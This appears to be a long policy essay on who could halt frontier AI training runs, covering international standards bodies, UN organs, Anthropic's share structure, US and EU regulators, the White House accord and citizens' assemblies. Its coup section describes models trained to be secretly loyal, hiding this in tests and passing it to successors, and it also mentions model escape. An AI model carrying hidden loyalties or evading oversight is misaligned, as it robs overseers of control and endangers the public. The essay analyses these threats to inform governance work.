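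Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) had proposed certifying countries instead of companies. A certified country would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to export specialised hardware to them. In the new essay, Trager suggests that the Netherlands could withhold its chipmaking machines, Germany its optical equipment, South Korea its memory chips, and Japan and Taiwan the materials for making chips. The standards might ban models that pose serious biological risks, require outside monitoring of developers, and allow AI to build its own successors only under strict supervision and with a reliable way to stop.

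Checking whether a country has adopted such standards would be easy, because laws are public. The organisation could find out whether American companies must report AI incidents without visiting the United States. It could also get data from cloud companies and from developers that agreed to share it. It could revise its rules quickly, as the FATF did when it adopted standards on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks.

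It is much harder to find out whether a country enforces its laws than whether it has passed them. The FATF judges the two separately, and its last full round of evaluations took about a decade. UN researchers estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1 per cent of the criminal money passing through the financial system. A body that makes money laundering somewhat harder is still worth having, but with superintelligence, one secret project in a country with excellent laws could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Trager accepts that his proposed organisation would leave gaps and presents it as a foundation for stronger measures.

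Another weakness is enforcement against great powers. The FATF's threats work largely because banks everywhere need dollars, so the United States has more influence over the FATF than the FATF has over the United States. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not blacklist Russia over the next two years, despite Ukraine's repeated requests. Trager expects the United States and China to join, especially if their trading partners do. But the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan all rely on American military protection and would hesitate to cut off American companies. China already cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, so it has less to lose from being cut off.

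Loss of access to customers may be a more practical threat. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that India, Japan, Brazil, the European Union and others allow into their markets only AI products that have passed agreed tests and independent audits. A company that sells worldwide would find it hard to give up all those markets. But product tests alone would not cover models that companies use only internally.

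According to Regroup Playbook, Amodei has backed a "global standards body", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants Washington to lead on shared standards for frontier models. Outside auditors also want an agreed benchmark, because each evaluator now uses its own. Lee suspects that some market leaders support restraint partly to protect their positions, and they could use detailed standards for the same purpose. That risk is smaller if the rules apply only to the largest models, because small companies would have nothing to certify.

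### What the United Nations can add

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025, and neither can restrict a training run. One, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts who summarise the evidence once a year without recommending particular policies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists this kind of body, modelled on the UN's climate panel, among the main options for governing AI internationally. The panel could help governments agree on how dangerous automated research has become, which would be useful to any of the four designs. But it cannot make companies show it their unreleased models, so it may know less than the developers do about the most urgent questions.

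The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings all the UN's members together to discuss AI. The General Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first meetings for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The Dialogue gives countries without frontier developers a place to be heard, but nobody has to act on what they say. Regroup Playbook reports that governments made very different proposals at the General Assembly in September 2026. Türkiye wanted a UN convention, Germany and Singapore wanted mandatory testing and incident reports, and Britain wanted global principles. More than 30 countries, led by Finland and Norway, signed a declaration that AI should stay under human direction and control, but they left open whether this requires a new institution.

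Governments are forming rival groups. In 2026 China announced a World AI Cooperation Organization with 38 countries. According to a column in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, all the founding members are partners in China's Belt and Road investment programme, and the United States has distanced itself from several UN bodies, including UNESCO and the World Health Organization. If China and the United States each develop standards with their own partners, companies will have to follow two sets of rules, and neither set will limit the other side's frontier projects.

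The Security Council has far more legal power. If it decides that something threatens international peace, it can bind every country, including those that voted against the measure or had no vote. But the United States and China can each veto such a decision, so the Council cannot impose a limit on either of them. Its formal meetings on AI, which began in July 2023, have produced briefings and speeches.

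The UN Security Council could turn a limit that Washington and Beijing had both accepted into law for every other country. Resolution 1540 of 2004 is a precedent. It requires all states to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, whether or not they have signed the treaties on those weapons. A similar resolution on large training runs would reach countries that had refused to join an AI agreement, and it could pass in days without needing approval from nearly 200 parliaments. Russia, Britain and France could also veto it, so Washington and Beijing would need their support.

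## Companies and national governments as decision-makers

Until governments create an international body with real powers, decisions about frontier models belong to the companies that train them and the governments of the countries where those companies operate. No US federal law requires a company to ask permission before a training run, so a halt to training in the United States would probably have to start inside a company.

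### Who could halt a run at Anthropic

Anthropic had to explain who controls it when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, sets up five classes of shares with different voting rights. The table shows how these rights would matter in a dispute over a training run.

| Who | Power over a training run | Main limit |
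| --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | can start, delay or stop it | the board can replace him |
| Board of directors | can order a halt | a trust elects most of the directors |
| Trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust | can replace those directors | cannot order a halt or dismiss Amodei |
| Seven co-founders | elect the other directors, with 50.1% of the general vote | do not elect the trust's directors |
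| Public shareholders | almost none | cannot outvote the founders |

Amodei can stop a training run, and Anthropic has already postponed its next large one. Stopping one against his wishes would be harder. The board could order it, and its safety and risk committee might recommend it. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) names the committee's members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

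If the directors sided with Amodei, the trust could intervene. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and who balance the public's interests against those of stockholders. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees can't dismiss Amodei themselves. They would have to replace directors until the board was willing to act, and the run would continue in the meantime.

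Anthropic's founders could resist its Long-Term Benefit Trust because they jointly own a single share that always carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that any four of the seven can decide how to use it. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Before the public offering, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* explained. The trust is therefore a better check on a chief executive who has lost his colleagues' support than on a company whose founders and staff all want to go ahead.

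Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its public mission against profit. In a listed company, Delaware law lets a shareholder with $2 million of stock sue directors who fail to do this. But courts accept almost any balance chosen by informed directors with no personal stake in the decision. The law would therefore protect a board that halted a training run at great cost, but would rarely force a board to halt one.

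Halting training could be expensive for Anthropic. Zvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Anthropic could use the chips to serve customers during a short halt, but in a long one those customers might leave for rivals with better models. Zvi interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, and will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

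Formal powers can also fail in practice. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who dismissed him lost their seats. A board that wants to stop a training run needs enough staff support to remain in place afterwards.

OpenAI's present structure includes a safety committee that can block the release of a model. The company agreed to this structure in October 2025 with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had to approve its conversion into an ordinary company with shares. One expert told Fortune that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public.

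### What regulators can order

American federal agencies mostly depend on AI companies' cooperation. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials met the leading developers at the White House in August 2026 to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models, but kept those rules private. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what the government has asked for or whether companies have complied.

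Some US states have binding AI laws. California makes large frontier developers publish a safety plan, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). These laws give regulators information they would not otherwise have, but they do not require a licence to train a model. A $1 million fine is also small compared with a large developer's revenue. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

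The European Union has stronger powers. Under its AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission when a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, and must assess and reduce any serious risks to the public. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model, order changes and remove it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue. The maximum fine would be about $1 billion for a company with revenue of $35 billion, which is what Anthropic took in over the year to September 2026.

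But the Act mainly covers models that companies offer in Europe, and it exempts military and national security uses. The Commission would struggle to stop a training run in Texas, or to control a model that an American company used only to help its own researchers. The prospect of losing European customers might still persuade a company to change its plans, unless it expected the next model to be worth more than the whole European market.

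The US Commerce Department can use export controls to deny developers in other countries the chips for a large training run, but these controls don't stop an American company that already has the chips from starting one.

Officials can also use government contracts to pressure companies. According to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sanctioned Anthropic under two supply-chain laws earlier in 2026, after it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government could use the same pressure on a reckless developer, but here it punished a company for limiting how its models could be used.

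### The White House accord

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) names the other signers as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI.

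The one-page document describes four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, during both training and use. They cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
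4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

These practices are sensible, but the accord doesn't specify when a company should stop, and it sets no threshold for capability or compute. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can choose its auditor and what to measure, so two clean reports may mean quite different things.

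The wording is also weak. The signers write that they "believe each company should implement" the four layers. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States observes that a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody can show that a company has broken such a promise. By law, that committee's own agreements must be verifiable and enforceable. The signers use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to set standards.

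The signers add that their companies "are committed to doing this", in the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is firmer than "should", but it sets no deadline or penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signers wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Until Congress does so, the accord gives no official the power to enforce them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might pursue a signer that falsely claimed to have had an audit, but probably not one that openly decided against an audit.

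The law firm Crowell &amp; Moring says even the promise to meet could create antitrust problems. It reports that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

The accord gained deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the companies to discuss how to carry it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their controls, and they will "aim" for their board committees to have met. Outsiders can check whether the companies meet most of these deadlines, but will have more trouble judging the quality of the standards, since each company writes its own.

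### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Its vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary for research; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. On 15 October they adopted a charter with a 120-day deadline, which falls on about 12 February 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

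They have asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government of hacks and other incidents. The group's leaders told companies they would not tolerate late notification, but did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting.

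According to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, the charter keeps companies as the main managers of risk, and the group recommends improvements that agencies can make with their existing powers. The government may extend the group's work or hand it to an agency. Clayton has rejected a pause, and he thinks the greater risk is that another country gets ahead.

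The Justice Department has its own task force, which coordinates investigations and prosecutions, with particular attention to foreign states, criminal groups and companies that break the law, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Prosecutors could act on theft or fraud, but they might have no case against a company that lawfully trained a model it could not control.

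The value of Michael's reporting system will depend partly on who receives the reports. Michael is also responsible for keeping the American military technologically ahead, so a report about a dangerous new ability could reach someone with a professional interest in using it.

### How a few people could take power

A superintelligence that reliably obeyed its owners would solve the alignment problem, but might give those owners control over everyone else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has estimated that only 1 to 10 people might hold this control. That is a judgement about organisations that do not exist yet, but four founders can already decide most shareholder votes at Anthropic. For now, those founders depend on employees, customers, courts and police.

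Anyone who seizes a country today needs many people to cooperate. When Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Suppose a plot needs n people, each has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The chance that it goes ahead is

0.95ⁿ

If a plot needs everyone's cooperation and each person independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is about 0.6 per cent with 100 people, 60 per cent with 10 and 86 per cent with 3. Real plots can survive some refusals, but AI that replaced soldiers and officials would remove most of the people who might refuse.

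In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought describe how a head of state could use AI to stage a coup, even in an established democracy. He could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that openly obey him, then order those systems to ignore the courts or an election result. This route needs no secret technical work, since governments have ordinary reasons to automate their armies and offices.

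Someone inside a company could also train a model to be secretly loyal to them. The model would behave normally in tests and act for that person later, perhaps after an army had put it in charge of weapons. If it also helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and eventually nearly every advanced system might share it.

The leading project might have abilities that nobody else could match. If AI research is automated, a lead of a few months might be enough to create that gap. A few people with exclusive access could then use millions of copies of a model to plan a coup, hack their opponents, design weapons and write propaganda. A politician and a company executive could also work together, with the politician supplying legal authority and the executive supplying the AI.

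Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, search them for secret loyalties, guard against tampering, and tell outsiders what their models can do and how they use their computers. They also want several independent groups to have access to the most powerful capabilities. They say governments should require these measures, buy military AI from more than one supplier, and ensure that no single person can direct enough military AI to take power.

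Dividing control over military AI seems the most dependable of these, because it works even if one model has a hidden flaw. Searching for secret loyalties is much less reliable, since nobody can yet read a model's goals from its weights. A model that refuses illegal orders would help stop an obvious coup, but a president's lawyers might tell it that an emergency made the order legal. Giving more groups access to a dangerous capability makes a monopoly less likely, but it also makes theft or misuse more likely.

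### Private companies under law

Amodei wants private companies to keep developing AI under laws with capability thresholds and outside checks, including embedded evaluators. Supporters of this approach think competing companies develop useful technology faster, and that a government can judge AI more honestly if it regulates it than if it owns it. Clayton wants less legislation than Amodei does. He thinks existing consumer protection and product liability laws can deal with the harms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

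Liability would not deter a reckless developer enough, because its owners can lose no more than the company is worth, and nobody could sue after an extinction. Anthropic expected its public offering to value it at about $1.5 trillion. If a company of that size took a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected loss would be $100 billion to the world but at most $15 billion to its owners.

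Clayton compares AI with aviation, where the government promoted the industry and safety together. But aviation officials can ground an aircraft, as they did with Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people. No American regulator has a comparable power to stop a training run, and with superintelligence the order would have to come before the first accident. The law could therefore restrain a reckless private developer only if Congress first gave someone that power.

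Private development protects against an abusive government better than government development does. A president who wanted to use a model to spy on his opponents would have to persuade a company to help, and its staff, directors or competitors might object. Anthropic's dispute with Hegseth shows that a company can refuse, but that refusing can hurt its business. Competition makes it easier for a company to refuse, but also easier for the government to turn to another supplier that may agree.

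An administration with the power to stop training runs might halt those of a company that had annoyed the president and leave a loyal company alone. Congress could reduce that danger by listing the permitted grounds for a stop in law, giving the power to an independent agency, and letting a court review each order within days, while the run stayed paused.

### A national project

Some people think superintelligence is too dangerous for any company to own. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts that the US government will lead an AI project by 2027 or 2028. He argues that no start-up could protect superintelligence from Chinese spies, and that Americans should trust a military chain of command and a tested constitution more than a company's chief executive. He thinks the companies would agree to work closely with the government, much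 as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, and doesn't expect soldiers to seize their laboratories. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China also recommended an AI programme like the Manhattan Project.

A president probably could not take over AI companies without authority from Congress. When Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled in June 1952 that he had no authority to do so. A smaller step would be for the government to take a golden share, which lets it veto certain company decisions. It took one in U.S. Steel in 2025, when a Japanese company bought the steelmaker, and could in principle take one in an AI company, with a veto over large training runs.

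A national project would be a very effective way to deal with a reckless private developer. The government could end competition between American companies, order an immediate halt and guard the model's weights. But the project itself might be reckless, especially if it believed China was close behind, and secrecy would hide its mistakes from independent scientists. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974, because many people thought it had neglected safety. A national AI project would need an outside regulator with clearance to see all of the project's work and the power to halt the project.

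An abusive government is a much bigger problem for this plan. The president would control the most capable AI in the country, with no rival company to refuse him or expose what he was doing. Aschenbrenner replies that American institutions have kept nuclear weapons under civilian control for decades. But a president could use a superintelligence to watch his opponents or run a government department, which he cannot do with nuclear weapons. Constitutional checks also depend on officials willing to disobey illegal orders, and the project's AI might replace them.

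Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar advise against a centralised project unless other risks make it necessary. If a government builds one anyway, they want it designed to resist coups from the start. Congress would need its own technical experts and direct access to the project's records, because committees that rely on briefings from the president's staff may learn about an abuse too late to stop it.

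### Wide shareholding

Bostrom proposes something closer to the present system in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). One or more companies would build AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy their shares. The host government would set safety rules, the companies would have stronger corporate governance than usual, and investors would have better protection against a government seizing their property. Countries could add international agreements where possible.

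Bostrom calls the model very imperfect, but he thinks it would be fairer to other countries than a national project. He also thinks it would be more practical than a joint international project, particularly if AGI arrives soon, because stock markets and company law already exist. A foreign government with a large stake would profit from the leading company's success, so it might feel less need to build a rival. That could reduce the hostility that makes races dangerous.

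The shares would be spread unequally, because the poorest half of the world's people own about 2 per cent of its wealth, according to the World Inequality Report 2022, and could buy very little. A fund could buy shares on their behalf. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, buying all of Anthropic and dividing it equally among everyone on Earth would cost about $180 a person. That is cheap if the company builds superintelligence, but the money would be wasted if it fails.

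Wide ownership would do little by itself to stop a reckless developer. Investors want to stay alive, but each one owns too little to change the company's behaviour and still hopes for a profit. Under Anthropic's structure, they could not change it even if they all agreed, because the founders keep control while the public can share the gains. This protects the founders from investors who want more caution as well as from those who want more speed. Like private development under law, Bostrom's plan relies on the host government's safety rules to prevent recklessness.

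Bostrom's model offers somewhat more protection against an abusive government. Seizing a company with owners in a hundred countries would anger many governments and scare investors away from the rest of the economy. An ordinary government would hesitate to do that, but a president who expected superintelligence to make him the most powerful person in history might do it anyway, because the computers would still be on his territory and foreign shareholders would have no army to defend them. The model would be stronger if several countries hosted essential parts of the system, though each of them could then threaten to withhold its part to get what it wanted.

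## What say the public and other countries would have

A common democratic principle is that people exposed to a serious danger should have a say in whether anyone creates it. An uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger a farmer in Kenya who has never used a chatbot as much as the people who built it. People who buy shares in an AI company choose to take a risk, but nobody has asked for the farmer's consent. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, reports Altman's view that "some bad things happening" is acceptable given what AI can offer, and replies that nobody elected him to make that choice.

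Those who would leave the decision to insiders say it is too technical, too urgent or too secret for the public. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said in 2023 that nobody in government could get the rules right, while the industry roughly could. Expertise helps a great deal in finding out whether a model can escape its test environment, but it helps less in deciding whether a cure for cancer is worth a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, since two equally good engineers can disagree about that. Courts already manage secrecy, since American juries decide espionage cases in which the judge allows summaries in place of classified documents. Urgency is harder to deal with, because nobody can consult the public in the hours after a model escapes. People would have to decide in advance what should happen and who may act.

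### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lottery to resemble the wider population, who study a question for weeks or months and then vote on recommendations. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose one for the whole world in their essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026).

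They think the companies and governments now racing are in what game theorists call a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone, and then the stag escapes. Everyone prefers the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts the others will stay. The stag stands for a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare for a temporary lead.

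The trust this takes depends on the number of hunters. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth S to each of n developers, racing alone is worth H, and a failed slowdown is worth nothing. If each of the others holds back with probability p, a developer does better by holding back when

S × pⁿ⁻¹ > H

If H is half of S, each developer needs to be only 50 per cent sure of its rival when there are two developers, but 87 per cent sure of every rival when there are six.

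Landemore and Tang want to raise that confidence with checks inside the companies and a witness that all sides trust. The evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do the checks. But the companies hire these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they use, so rivals, especially rival governments, have little reason to trust their findings. An assembly independent of both developers and national governments might be more credible.

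The plan works only if the race is a stag hunt. Someone who expects superintelligence to make its first owner dominant may value a secret lead more than a shared slowdown, and hearing that rivals are holding back would then encourage racing. In the racing model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a team can gain by cheating even when it knows its rival is honest. It is also unclear how much assurance an assembly would add, because its members could not inspect a training run and would depend on the evaluators. Still, people might believe a finding more readily if ordinary citizens from many countries had questioned the evaluators.

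A month earlier, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore had described three stages by which a worldwide deliberation could reach a decision. First, AI models would ask people around the world what they want from the technology, through services such as ChatGPT, and draft a short statement within months. Then people would debate the draft online and revise it. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would send their conclusions to a global assembly, which could approve, amend or replace the text. If superintelligence arrived too soon for the last stage, there would at least be a draft.

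The first stage fits badly with the independence that Landemore asked for in September, because the companies' own models would collect and summarise opinions about those companies. She recognises part of the problem, citing an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 frontier models with survey answers from 88 countries. It found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and that some models were more secular or individualist than any society. The draft would also exclude the roughly one-quarter of the world's people who are offline.

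The nearest precedent for a worldwide lottery is the 2021 Global Assembly on climate change. Its organisers used a computer lottery to pick 100 points on the globe, with more points where more people live. Local groups recruited several candidates near each point, and a second lottery chose 100 members who matched the world's population in age, sex, education and other traits. They met online for about eleven weeks with interpreters and facilitators, read material that scientists helped write, and drafted a declaration in small groups.

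A sample of 100 is small enough to miss a narrow majority. If 55 per cent of the world holds some view, there is about an 82 per cent chance that most of 100 randomly chosen people hold it, and over a 99.9 per cent chance with 1,000 people. The sample is also skewed towards people who are willing to take part. When the British Parliament's climate assembly invited 30,000 households in 2019, fewer than 2,000 people accepted. The organisers of a global assembly on AI would also have to recruit about 17 of every 100 members in China, where they would need the government's permission and members might be afraid to contradict it.

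Nobody would be legally obliged to obey the assembly's decision. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. Under her proposal, countries that refused to take part would also be excluded from joint safety research and from favourable arrangements for chips and computing power. Those penalties would need the support of the governments that control the chips, so the assembly could decide independently but would rely on those governments for enforcement. If the decision gained force as a norm only over decades, that might also be too late.

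Smaller citizens' assemblies could have more power. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes an American council of 100 people, chosen at random for two-year terms and briefed for three months. The council would select three model constitutions, the documents that companies use to guide how their models behave. The government would then buy AI only from developers who trained a model on one of the three. But experts in government and industry would compile the briefings, and the companies would submit many of the constitutions, so the council might have to choose between documents that its members would never have written. Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas would go further inside one company, OpenAI. As Democracy Without Borders explains, they would add a worldwide citizens' assembly to its board or replace the board's appointed members with one,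 because the company's leaders have a conflict of interest. That assembly could in principle halt a training run, though OpenAI would first have to agree to create it.

### What earlier assemblies changed

Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 99 citizens and a chair. It recommended ending the country's constitutional ban on abortion, an issue politicians had avoided for decades, and two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum in May 2018. It also voted by 89 per cent to tax greenhouse gas emissions from farming, but Ireland has still not introduced the tax. Members studied both questions in much the same way. The government held a referendum on abortion but could ignore the farming recommendation, which would have angered a powerful industry.

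France's Citizens' Convention on Climate brought together 150 people for nine months in 2019 and 2020. They made 149 proposals, and President Macron promised to take up all but three. Ministers and parliament then dropped or weakened many of them. When the members met again in February 2021, they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work. The Global Assembly presented its declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, but no government had to respond to it.

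The most recent large deliberation to cover AI ended in November 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states met three times over three months and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations. They covered AI along with several other topics, including social media, education and crisis preparedness. The Commission promised only that the proposals would inform its work. It had held ten earlier panels with about 2,000 members in total, according to *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay by an advocate of such panels.

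These cases suggest that ordinary people can handle difficult subjects, and that their influence depends mostly on what the authorities agree to do before the assembly meets. Two contributors to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* similarly warn that online consultations can attract many people without giving them any influence. An AI assembly would face resistance from companies far richer than Ireland's farmers.

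Some critics think choosing citizens by lottery is undemocratic even when governments listen to the people chosen. The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?* accuses Landemore, who would replace elected politicians with randomly chosen citizens, of taking the democracy out of democracy. Voters cannot choose people picked at random, or vote them out as they can politicians. The criticism has less force against a global assembly on AI, because it would not replace any election and voters already cannot dismiss the people who decide how fast frontier models improve.

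### When companies asked the public

In *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI's leaders promised to experiment with ways for the public to set limits on AI. Three days later, in May 2023, the company offered ten grants of $100,000 each to develop ways of deciding which rules its systems should follow. The programme, called "Democratic Inputs to AI", drew nearly 1,000 applicants, according to Landemore, who advised it. OpenAI said at the start that the results would not bind the company.

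A team led by Andrew Konya asked Americans how a chatbot should handle questions about medicine, vaccines and wars. Participants suggested and rated ideas online. Software found the ideas that people from different groups supported, and GPT-4 turned these into draft rules, which experts and the public revised. The process took two weeks, involved more than 1,500 people and cost about $10,000. Between 75 and 81 per cent of people supported the finished rules, including at least 70 per cent of every large demographic group.

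The Meaning Alignment Institute, another grant winner, asked 500 Americans what a chatbot should consider when, for example, a girl asks it for advice about an abortion. Participants described the values they wanted it to follow and compared them with other people's. The institute combined the comparisons into a map of which values people considered wiser in each situation. Of the participants, 89 per cent said the process had represented them well.

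OpenAI reported in January 2024 that the teams had also struggled to reach people with poor internet access and to reconcile those with strong opinions, and that some participants changed their views from one day to the next. The company set up a small team to continue the work. In August 2025 it published a survey of about 1,000 people on how its models should behave, and it changed some of its rules in response. Landemore concludes that the programme fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have done.

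Other companies have also consulted the public. In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit partner asked about 1,000 Americans for principles and trained a test model on them. In some areas its answers were less biased than the standard model's. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. But Landemore notes that a small internal team rewrote Claude's constitution in January 2026, with help from some outside experts and the model itself. Meta gathered nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in 2022 to discuss harassment in virtual reality, and held two forums on generative AI with more than 1,000 people each.

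This work shows that consulting thousands of people is cheap and quick. But the companies chose the questions, most of which were about how a product should behave. Letting the public decide how a chatbot discusses abortion costs a company little, whereas a public vote to delay its next model could cost it billions of dollars.

### What the polls say

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, but the size of the majority depends on the question. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026 in which between 55 and 77 per cent said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. One of the most recent, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, appeared in October (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

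Earlier polls gave respondents other choices. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* covers one from 2025. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* and Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) cover two more, both from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution.

| Poll | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 (Los Angeles Times) | US adults | AI is developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow" | 64%, 27%, 8% |
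| Wall Street Journal, 2026 (Austin) | Americans | pause AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place | 63% in favour |
| Axios Harris, 2025 (The Daily Beast) | American public | get AI right even if progress is slower, or advance rapidly despite errors | 77%, 23% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2024 (TIME) | 1,040 voters | "a careful controlled approach", or as fast as possible to be first | 75% of each main party chose the careful approach |
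| AI Policy Institute, 2023 (Axios) | 1,001 voters | slow AI development down, or speed it up | 72%, 8% |

A random sample of about 1,000 people has a margin of error of roughly 3 percentage points, which is too small to explain most of the differences. Wording probably explains more. Few people will say they would rather rush and make mistakes, and the 2024 question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign enemies. AP-NORC's wording is more neutral, so its 64 per cent is more convincing. About three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans gave that answer.

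About eight in ten people told AP-NORC it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half gave the same priority to competition with China. These results give a government good reason to believe that voters would accept some restraint, and they are evidence against the claim that the public wants to win the race at any cost.

But the answers don't show which policy people want. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may want to protect jobs, stop a data centre nearby or prevent human extinction. A truck driver told the Los Angeles Times that he feared self-driving trucks most, and a ban on superintelligence could leave those on the road. The questions in the table also don't mention the medicines or income people would lose in a halt, so the answers can't show how long people would support one. If the "public buy-in"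 that the Statement on Superintelligence demands means the agreement of the world's public, no American poll could provide it, because American adults are about 3 per cent of humanity.

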